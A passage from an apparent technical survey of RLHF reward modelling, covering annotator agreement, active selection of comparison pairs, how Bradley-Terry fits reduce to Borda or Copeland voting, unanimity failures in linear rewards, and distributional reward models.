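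Some responses are also harder to judge than others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings instead of a single score. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which ratings are continuous and every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape. A wide distribution can represent uncertainty, and one with two peaks can represent a response that raters either love or hate. The method beat earlier reward models by 2.9% to 7.4% on benchmarks, but many of those used different base models and training data, so the distributions may not account for the whole improvement.

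### How often annotators agree

In *TaP* (2025), people judging 300 pairs agreed with one another close to 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for InstructGPT's annotators. Language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but annotators that agree can be making the same mistakes.

Agreement rates limit how accurate a reward model can appear. If an annotator makes the more popular choice with probability q, two independent annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% implies q ≈ 0.84 if every pair is equally difficult. If some pairs are obvious and others are coin tosses, the average q can be as low as 0.73. A perfect reward model would therefore match between 73% and 84% of individual labels. The InstructGPT reward model's 72% accuracy could be close to this limit or well below it, depending on how difficulty varies between pairs.

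Individuals are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where one annotator had scored responses to similar prompts. In PRISM, a data set of rated conversations, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of those cases. In PluriHarms, another data set, the figure was about a third. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so not all of this variation is error. These are also scores, which can be noisier than comparisons.

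### Which pairs to ask about

The bound from Zhu and colleagues suggests collecting labels for pairs whose feature difference is least covered by the existing data, such as B and C in their example. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours nearly tied pairs, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. Its algorithms have a guarantee on the number of labels they need and consistently improved on earlier methods in tests of reward-model accuracy and best-of-N selection.

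This advice seems to conflict with the finding that wider gaps produce better reward models. Under Bradley-Terry, the information in an answer is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in features, where p is the probability that one response beats the other. A near-tie maximises p(1 − p), but comparing nearly identical responses gives little information because their features barely differ. If the reward gap grows in proportion to the difference in features, the information is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. In that case, the best questions compare responses that differ substantially but whose order is still in some doubt.

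In simulations, choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) gave 100 items hidden values and adapted the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar scores. Their best version chose the pairs with the least predictable outcomes and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. But each item was compared dozens of times, which is much closer to Chatbot Arena than to a data set where most responses appear once, so the savings may not carry over to such data.

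Results with language models are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that its selection methods produced significantly better reward models and policies than fixed rules. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit over random pairs in online DPO, although selection took about 20 times as long per cycle. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain and then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward, which is almost the opposite of choosing near-ties. The method did help one small model, Gemma 2B, whose benchmark scores collapsed in some runs with random pairs.

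A developer can also put more effort into each comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing the winner from a larger set of candidates when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons from smaller sets when labels are cheap. It gives an upper limit of log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, for finding the best of N candidates, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, a tournament has three rounds but seven comparisons, so the extra effort is larger than the recommendation assumes, unless people can spot the best candidate at a glance.

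Tests with real people have been less encouraging than those with simulated labels. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. had already found little benefit from asking about pairs on which their reward networks disagreed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several selection methods on control tasks with crowdsourced labels, and none beat its own version with randomly chosen questions. None of the reward models predicted the crowd's choices well either. The methods assumed a single annotator, so they may have wrongly treated differences between people as uncertainty that more questions could resolve.

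## Which voting rule does training on pooled comparisons carry out?

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true reward, but some disagreement comes from stable differences in preference. For example, one reader consistently wants a short answer and another a full one. A developer who pools their choices and fits one reward still gets a single ranking. In effect, the fit counts votes, and if the reward for each response can take any value, it ranks the responses by their Borda scores.

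The Borda score of a response is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response from the comparison pool. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A candidate's Borda score is its total points divided by the product of the number of voters and the number of rivals.

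### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Suppose there are n responses to a prompt, annotators compare every pair equally often, and there is so much data that sampling error disappears. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −Σ p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over every pair in both orders. At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to each reward is zero. For response a, this means

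Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)] = 0,

where the sum runs over the other responses b. The win probabilities that the model predicts for a therefore have the same total as the observed ones, and that total is n − 1 times a's Borda score. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also met itself, gives

f(r(a)) = (n − 1) × Borda(a) + 1/2, where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)) over all n responses.

The function f is the same for every response, and it increases with t because every sigmoid does. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

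The proof doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they do, the Borda order is the same as the order of the true rewards, so the theorem matters most when they don't. The proof does assume that a finite best fit exists. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, guarantee one by adding a small penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, but f is still increasing, so the proof still works.

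Most of this result is much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality of predicted and observed wins back to Zermelo's chess paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the model had generated the results. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the connection with Borda voting in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

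The theorem also covers DPO, which minimises the same loss with the implicit reward in place of r. If the policy is flexible enough, DPO multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher. IPO is even more closely connected to the Borda score, because the average win rate in its objective is that score.

### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. But all five annotators prefer B to C, so B has the highest Borda score, (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, compared with (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 for A and (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 for C.

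The best Bradley-Terry fit has rewards of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of rewards can match all three observed shares. The fit instead matches each response's total number of wins, and it ranks B above A even though a majority prefers A to B. The policy then magnifies this error. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the best policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

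Without C in the pool, the only remaining comparison is A against B, which A wins 60% of the time. A's reward is therefore 0.41 higher than B's, and the best policy writes A about 58 times as often as B, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The same pattern appeared in the simulation described earlier, where adding a third option made RLHF switch from one of the original two to the other.

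The outcome also depends on how often each response appears in the pool. If developers draw both responses in a pair at random, A gets a higher reward than B when C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B gets the higher reward when C makes up more. Adding paraphrases of C can therefore switch the winner from A to B. Collecting comparisons of pairs, rather than choices from larger sets, prevents similar responses from splitting a vote, but it doesn't prevent this switch. Halpern and colleagues consider the problem especially likely with language models, which tend to produce many versions of a few answers. The result therefore depends partly on which model generates the responses and on any filtering afterwards.

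Whether B is the wrong answer is a matter of judgement. Two of the five annotators ranked A last, and none ranked B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, which often makes it choose a compromise over a response supported by a narrow majority. The classic criticism of Borda is that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

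### Votes and average benefit

A vote also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

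Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility when they see the information, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Showing it raises average utility by 3.2 points but wins only 20% of comparisons. If customers gave accurate scores on a common scale, a model trained by regression would learn the averages and give showing the information the higher score.

The two measures can disagree even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with another set of three responses. The first has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a value of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who values the first, and 1 for the remaining 10%. The third has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, but the Borda scores are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.25, so the second response gets the highest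 reward.

This happens because the Borda score replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for the whole pool. Someone whose education depends on the grant and someone who mildly prefers the information can both rank it first, and it then gets the same percentile from each. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme utilities also has advantages, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

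Ordinary inconsistency does not cause this conflict. If the deviations from average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the Borda order matches the order of the averages under mild conditions. This requirement on the deviations is close to the random-utility assumption behind the Bradley-Terry model. The requirement is not met when people differ more about some responses than about others, as they do about the grant.

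No algorithm can always rank responses by their average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In a second population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. A and B each win half the comparisons in both populations. An algorithm given only these results must produce the same ranking for both populations, so it will be wrong for at least one.

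Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but not enough to determine the average strength. If everyone prefers y1 to y2 by 0.41 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, y1 wins 60% of the time. It also wins 60% of the time if half the population prefers it by 5 and the other half prefers y2 by about 1.34. The average preference for y1 in the second case is 1.83, more than four times as large.

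Halpern and colleagues report a 2025 result by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang on how much average reward can be lost by choosing the Borda winner. In their model, each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the person chooses y1 over y2 with probability σ(η × (reward of y1 − reward of y2)), where a larger η means more consistent choices. When η is large, the best response can have an average reward about η times that of the Borda winner. The worst-case ratio may be higher, but it is at most on the order of η². No rule that uses one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio better than about η/2. Much of the possible loss therefore comes from the comparisons themselves, though the Borda rule can add to it. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller.

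### An incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the five-annotator example, three annotators favour A, but B wins. Suppose two of those three falsely say that C is better than B. B's share against C falls from 100% to 60%, and its Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A's score is still 0.6, so A now gets the highest reward.

The tactic can also rank a worse response above a better one. If all three lie, C's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to 0.4, although all five annotators think C is worse than B.

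Siththaranjan and colleagues base their claim about the incentive to misreport preferences on earlier work on the Borda count, and don't test whether annotators act on it. A paid contractor who sees a few pairs and doesn't know how others will vote has little opportunity or reason to misreport. An organised group that rates a public chatbot's responses might have both. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive altogether. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-random rule for choosing among three or more possible winners sometimes rewards lying, unless one voter decides everything.

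### Hidden context

The Borda theorem also applies when a single annotator's choices depend on something the reward model can't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such influence hidden context, which could be the annotator's identity, the date or the instructions for a particular batch of labels. If z is the hidden context and u(y, z) is the utility of response y in that context, the data show only how often u(y1, z) exceeds u(y2, z) as z varies. The theorem treats each context as a voter.

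Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of one reward. In one version the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for a normal distribution, and the loss for a pair is

loss = −log Φ((m_w − m_l)/√(s_w² + s_l²)),

where w marks the chosen response and l the rejected one. This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each response. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values, much like the method described earlier that predicts a distribution over ratings.

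The first test used made-up items, each with a number a from 0 to 1. An item's utility was a if a was below 0.8. Above 0.8, it was either 2a or zero with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. Average utility therefore rises steadily to 1, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at a = 0.8. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda score, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional models correctly showed a wide spread above 0.8.

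The larger test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the original data, the prompt usually showed which standard applied, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard from the reward model, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. The experiment therefore tests a conflict that the researchers deliberately strengthened. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

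They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The cautious versions scored each reply by the first percentile of its distribution instead of the mean, so a reply scored well only if it was acceptable in nearly every context.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
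|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model preferred the harmful reply about half as often as the standard model trained on both sets, but it was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A distributional model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so cautious scoring favoured the refusal. The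 researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

Developers can also use the spread to check a data set for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in utility explained by the response rather than hidden context. For the normal-distribution models, it was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both.

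These distributions still come from comparisons, so the limit on recovering average utility applies to them too. The loss also treats the two responses' utilities as independent, although the same annotator judges both in the same context. A wide spread is better evidence of disagreement about a response than of how much each group values it. When developers know which standard each label followed, they can train separate reward models and combine them explicitly.

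### What majority labels change

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, though it may look like a way to remove noise. In the five-annotator example, the shares preferring A to B and A to C both rise from 60% to 100%, while the share preferring B to C stays at 100%. The totals in the proof then count how many rivals each response beats by a majority, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Ranking by that count is the Copeland rule, and it puts A first.

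Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels follows this rule, and recommend using majority labels when several people label each pair. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because it beats every rival and no other response can. Adding another response doesn't change this as long as the winner beats it too. A fit to the soft labels described earlier, which record the share of annotators on each side, still follows the Borda rule.

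The proof assumes that a finite best fit exists, but none exists when there is a Condorcet winner, because that response wins every comparison in the majority labels. The small penalty on squared rewards fixes this and preserves the Copeland order. In practice, developers would also need a limit like this to keep a three-to-two vote from influencing the policy too much, because majority labels are the same for a narrow win and a unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more annotators and much more data.

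Some voting rules can't be calculated from pooled pairs. Suppose one voter ranks the responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied, and B and C have one first place each. If the voters instead ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still be tied, but A and C would have the first places. A rule that counts first places therefore needs information that the pairs don't contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only rule awarding points by rank that a developer can calculate from pairwise shares alone.

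### Does RLHF respect majorities in practice?

RLHF can overrule majorities, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it rarely does so in practice, because usually only one person labels each pair. The recorded share of annotators who prefer a given response is then always 0% or 100%, so pooled labels and majority labels are the same, and the Borda and Copeland orders coincide. They prove that if exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt, the fit puts a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one. If the labels are consistent with a complete ranking, the fit recovers that ranking.

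The assumption that each pair is labelled exactly once is fairly realistic. Labelling every pair twice would double the cost, and for InstructGPT a single annotator ranked all the responses shown together, though the researchers dropped tied pairs. The assumption fails for other data sets, including the HelpSteer2 preferences described earlier, where several annotators judged each pair. It holds for the many data sets with only two responses per prompt, but there the theorem guarantees only that the fitted model agrees with the single recorded choice.

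A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns majorities among the recorded labels, not among people. Suppose the five annotators in the example represent the population, and a developer picks one at random for each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. The fit reflects the recorded labels every time, yet it puts A, the population's Condorcet winner, first only 36% of the time. If one random annotator ranks all three responses, the figure rises to 60%, because the fit then puts that person's favourite first.

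The theorem also gives every response its own reward, whereas a real reward model shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose thousands of prompts each have responses like A, B and C, with one label for every pair. A network with no information about which annotator labelled which prompt does best by learning the overall shares of 60%, 60% and 100%. It then ranks B first, as if all five annotators had labelled every pair. One label per pair therefore prevents Borda counting only if the network memorises individual labels, which developers try to avoid.

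Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's tendency to follow the majority "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling. They don't test whether this tendency explains RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that annotators mostly agree on which responses are better for many of the tasks developers use to measure success, such as following instructions. When nearly everyone prefers the same response, the Borda and Copeland rules both choose it.

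## Can the learned reward go against a preference that everyone shares?

A reward model can score response y1 below response y2 even when every annotator prefers y1. This can't happen if each response's reward can be set independently. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda score, and y1 has a higher score than y2. Any consistent annotator who prefers y2 to a third response also prefers y1 to it, so y1 beats each other response at least as often as y2 does. But a real reward model computes every reward from the same parameters. Training can't change one reward without changing others, and the best overall fit may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

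### Two tests from voting theory

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge learned rewards by two requirements:

- **Unanimity**, also called Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it must get the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, then training must return it.

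The Bradley-Terry fit fails the second test even when the rewards are unconstrained. In the earlier example with five annotators, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fit puts B first. Unanimity is a much weaker requirement, and every standard voting rule satisfies it.

Large groups of people rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If the two voters are helpfulness and harmlessness, a learned reward that violates unanimity can be higher for a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

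### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues use the same linear reward as Zhu and colleagues, r(y) = θ · φ(y), with fixed features φ(y). Each annotator also has a private weight vector and ranks the responses by it. Training chooses the θ that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) ℓ(r(y′) − r(y)),

where n(y, y′) is the number of annotators who prefer y to y′, and the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. Setting ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t) gives the Bradley-Terry loss.

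A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, only two of the six rankings are possible, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. Ge and colleagues call the problem of choosing among the possible rankings linear social choice.

Their main theorem shows that for every convex loss that drops below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or never decreasing, there are responses and annotators for which training fails both tests. This includes the hinge and exponential losses as well as Bradley-Terry, and replacing the sigmoid with Thurstone's normal curve wouldn't prevent the failures.

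### Six responses and three annotators

The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In the numerical version below, annotators 1 and 2 rank responses by the weights (1, 3), and annotator 3 ranks them by (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Rank for annotators 1 and 2 | Rank for annotator 3 | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
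| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| C | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer C′ to C, but the fit scores C higher. It fails the majority test too, because the ranking that annotators 1 and 2 share agrees with every majority, and the weights (1, 3) would produce it. (The published proof gives the first group's weights as (1, 1), which would rank C above C′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note the mistake and say that the theorem survives its correction.)

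The fitted weights are about 0.42 and 0.09. C′ would score above C only if the second weight were more than twice the first. B's lead over C would then be more than three times A's lead over B, although annotators prefer B to C exactly as often as they prefer A to B. Twelve of the fifteen pairs compare a version of one letter with a version of another, and they pull the two leads towards equality. The pair C′ and C pulls the other way, but only weakly, because the two responses have almost the same features, so changing the weights barely changes the gap between their scores. If each response had its own free reward, training could raise the reward of C′ directly.

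The learned reward can go against a unanimous preference partly because annotators disagree on other comparisons. If they all shared one ranking, training could keep improving the fit by making the weights larger, and would eventually put every pair in the right order. When annotators disagree, large reward gaps can worsen the fit because some people chose the other response. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this effect to a finite budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or whose responses have very different features. They also show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure even with only one annotator.

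For the two responses in the example, the error is small. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces C and C′ equally often, the best policy produces C about 1.5 times as often as C′. The error can be much larger for a response that nobody compared. Suppose the policy produces one with features (−2, 1), which differs from C in the same direction as C′ but by 20 times as much. Every annotator would prefer it to C, yet its reward is about 0.76 lower. This is a good reason to require unanimity for all possible feature vectors, as Hollender and Kraiczy do in the second half of their paper, not only for the responses in the data.

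### Would a more flexible reward help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both tests can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. Unanimity can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up, if its parameters have a suitable limit.

The counterexamples need more responses as the model gets larger. For polynomials of degree k, the construction needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So a larger model can avoid the failure on any particular small set of responses, but it will still fail on some larger set. Nasipuri and colleagues show that if each response has d features and the feature vectors have no special alignment, a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses. A reward model's last layer typically has thousands of features,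 but a preference data set usually contains far more responses than that, and the same weights have to score the responses to every prompt.

### Repairs and their costs

Training on majority labels makes a free reward follow the Copeland rule. For a linear reward, Ge and colleagues prove that it restores majority consistency under nearly every non-decreasing loss. It doesn't restore unanimity, and neither does any other rule for linear rewards that uses only which response each majority prefers. Their proof uses a case in which no weights can produce the majority ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Majority labels don't identify the unanimous pairs, so the rule can't reliably avoid reversing one of them.

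The rule that Ge and colleagues propose keeps the unanimous pairs as fixed constraints. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those that some weight vector can put there without changing the places already filled or reversing any unanimous pair. In the example, it returns A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The rule passes both tests, and a winner never loses because someone moves it up in their ranking.

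The rule requires solving up to about m²/2 linear programs for m responses, or two million for 2,000 responses. It also requires the majority's choice on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs. When each pair has only one label, developers would have to estimate both. If no weights satisfy all the unanimous pairs, the rule returns nothing. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every annotator's ranking is itself linear in the features. For RLHF, a further drawback is that the rule determines only the order of the responses, while the policy's training also depends on the size of the reward gaps.

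Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss but change the data. They prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity, even for unseen responses, if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators have different weights. Majority consistency can still fail, though they question whether it is desirable here. With two groups of annotators, it would make the learned weights jump from one group's to the other's when the first group's share falls from 51% to 49%.

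Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this changes the fitted weights to about 0.27 and 1.14, which is enough to make C′ score above C. In general, neither equal lengths nor uniform directions are enough on their own. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons, or collecting more of them, to even out the directions, but they don't test either idea. Covering the directions evenly would be hard for a language model, because the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

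### How often does it happen with real rankings?

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and relax the reward instead. Like AuxDPO, their method adds an adjustable number, here called slack, to each response's reward:

r(y) = θ · φ(y) + s(y).

A linear program adds slack to a linear reward, using the smallest total that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a fixed margin. If the majorities form cycles, the method breaks them by dropping some majority pairs, but never a unanimous one. A solution exists for any set of annotator rankings. But a new response has no slack, so the deployed reward must use only the linear part, which can still order both unanimous and majority pairs wrongly. A second version of the program reduces these errors by also penalising the linear part when it falls short of the margin.

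They tested the linear parts on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on the topic they were discussing. Each run used 500 questions and 2,000 statements, with 768 features per statement from a frozen sentence encoder.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
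|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| Linear program, least slack | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Linear program with penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, and Bradley-Terry reversed roughly one in 45 of those. Most of its reversals were on pairs where the five people disagreed. These counts come from the rankings the researchers used for fitting, so they don't show which method would rank new statements best. The researchers also limited the Bradley-Terry weights to between −1 and 1 and ran a general-purpose solver for at most 100 steps, which may have worsened its results.

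All the methods did worse with fewer features, and the programs often lost their advantage on unanimous pairs to Bradley-Terry. When the researchers compressed the features of the 2,000 statements to 250, Bradley-Terry reversed 6.3% of unanimous pairs and the program with the penalty reversed 8.0%. Bradley-Terry had the lowest rate of the three methods in five of the eight compressed settings, though it reversed more of the other majority pairs in all eight. It probably did better on unanimous pairs because its loss gives more weight to a vote of five to nothing than to one of three to two, whereas the programs weight them equally. A developer who mainly wants to avoid reversing unanimous preferences could therefore do better with the Bradley-Terry loss when features are limited.

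### Near-duplicate responses

As the five-annotator example showed, adding paraphrases of one answer to the comparison pool can reverse the order of two others. This problem comes from the Borda rule, so it occurs even when each response's reward can be set independently. The table shows how the gap between A and B in that example depends on the number of versions of C, assuming annotators split evenly between any two versions and compare every pair equally often.

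| Versions of C in the pool | Reward of B minus reward of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.36 |

B gains because it beats every version of C unanimously, while A beats each of them by only three votes to two.

In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang formalised what should happen instead, and Halpern and colleagues describe their definition in a survey. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response y′ very similar to an existing response y gives y and y′ nearly equal rewards and barely changes the rewards of all the earlier responses. More exactly, for every tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that, whenever y′ is within ε of y, the rewards of y and y′ differ by at most δ and the reward of each earlier response changes by at most δ.

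Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues fix it by giving each response a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. The new loss is

−Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where P(y ≻ y′) is the share of annotators who prefer y to y′ and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. The first sum runs over all pairs in both orders. If A, B and C each start with a weight of 1/3, a paraphrase of C splits C's share, and the two versions get about 1/6 each. Apart from the small effect of the penalty, B's lead over A then stays at 0.31 however many paraphrases the pool contains. B still beats the majority's choice, because the weights leave the Borda rule in place.

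The guarantee requires that people's preferences change smoothly with distance, so it depends on how the developer measures distance. "Take both tablets together" and "Never take both tablets together" are close in wording but opposite in meaning. A measure based on wording would make them share one weight, and preferences between them would not change smoothly. The choice of response space also matters, because a bizarre response far from all the others is the nearest one to a large region and so gets a large weight, even if nobody would want anything in that region. Halpern and colleagues write that the method moves the burden from detecting duplicates to "specifying when responses count as close".

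### What changes when the features are trained too

The unanimity theorems assume fixed features, which Halpern and colleagues call an analytically convenient special case. Developers usually train the whole network, which could separate the features of C and C′ in a direction that reflects the annotators' shared preference. A network with billions of parameters could probably reproduce any order of its training responses, but developers usually stop after one pass, well before it fits every pair. Its rewards for new responses also still depend on shared parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that unanimity can fail for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed size. The Habermas Machine counts come from a frozen encoder, so they are weak evidence of how often a fully trained reward model would reverse a unanimous preference.

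In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible, into two parts to separate what better features can fix from what they can't. The first is the information lost when the features make different responses look identical. Two such responses must get the same reward, so unanimity fails if everyone prefers one of them. The second is the remaining disagreement that no single reward can fit, such as a majority cycle.

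In the earlier two-to-one cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best fit had an excess loss of 0.038. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the preferences for A over B and for B over C average out to an even split, which hides the cycle, and all of the excess loss belongs to the first part. With features that separate all three responses, the cycle is visible and the excess loss is still 0.038, but all of it belongs to the second part.

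In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that adding features reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. An unrestricted reward can ignore extra features, so adding them can't raise the lowest total it could reach. The pattern must therefore come from limits on the data, the fitting or the rewards allowed. Dong and colleagues also model repeated rounds in which developers retrain the features and the reward together while the policy shifts towards responses with higher rewards. They prove that neither the error from coarse features nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next.

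## What can be trained in place of one score for everyone?

Suppose 20 annotators rank three responses to the same prompt, and most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this majority cycle, so better features can't help a reward model fit it.

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

Annotators who are each consistent can still have cyclic preferences as a group. For example, they might prefer A to B by 11 votes to 9, B to C by 12 to 8, and C to A by 13 to 7. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives B and C the same reward and puts A 0.20 lower, even though a majority prefers A to B. Alternatives to a single score either train on the pairwise preferences themselves or keep several scores.

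### How common are cycles?

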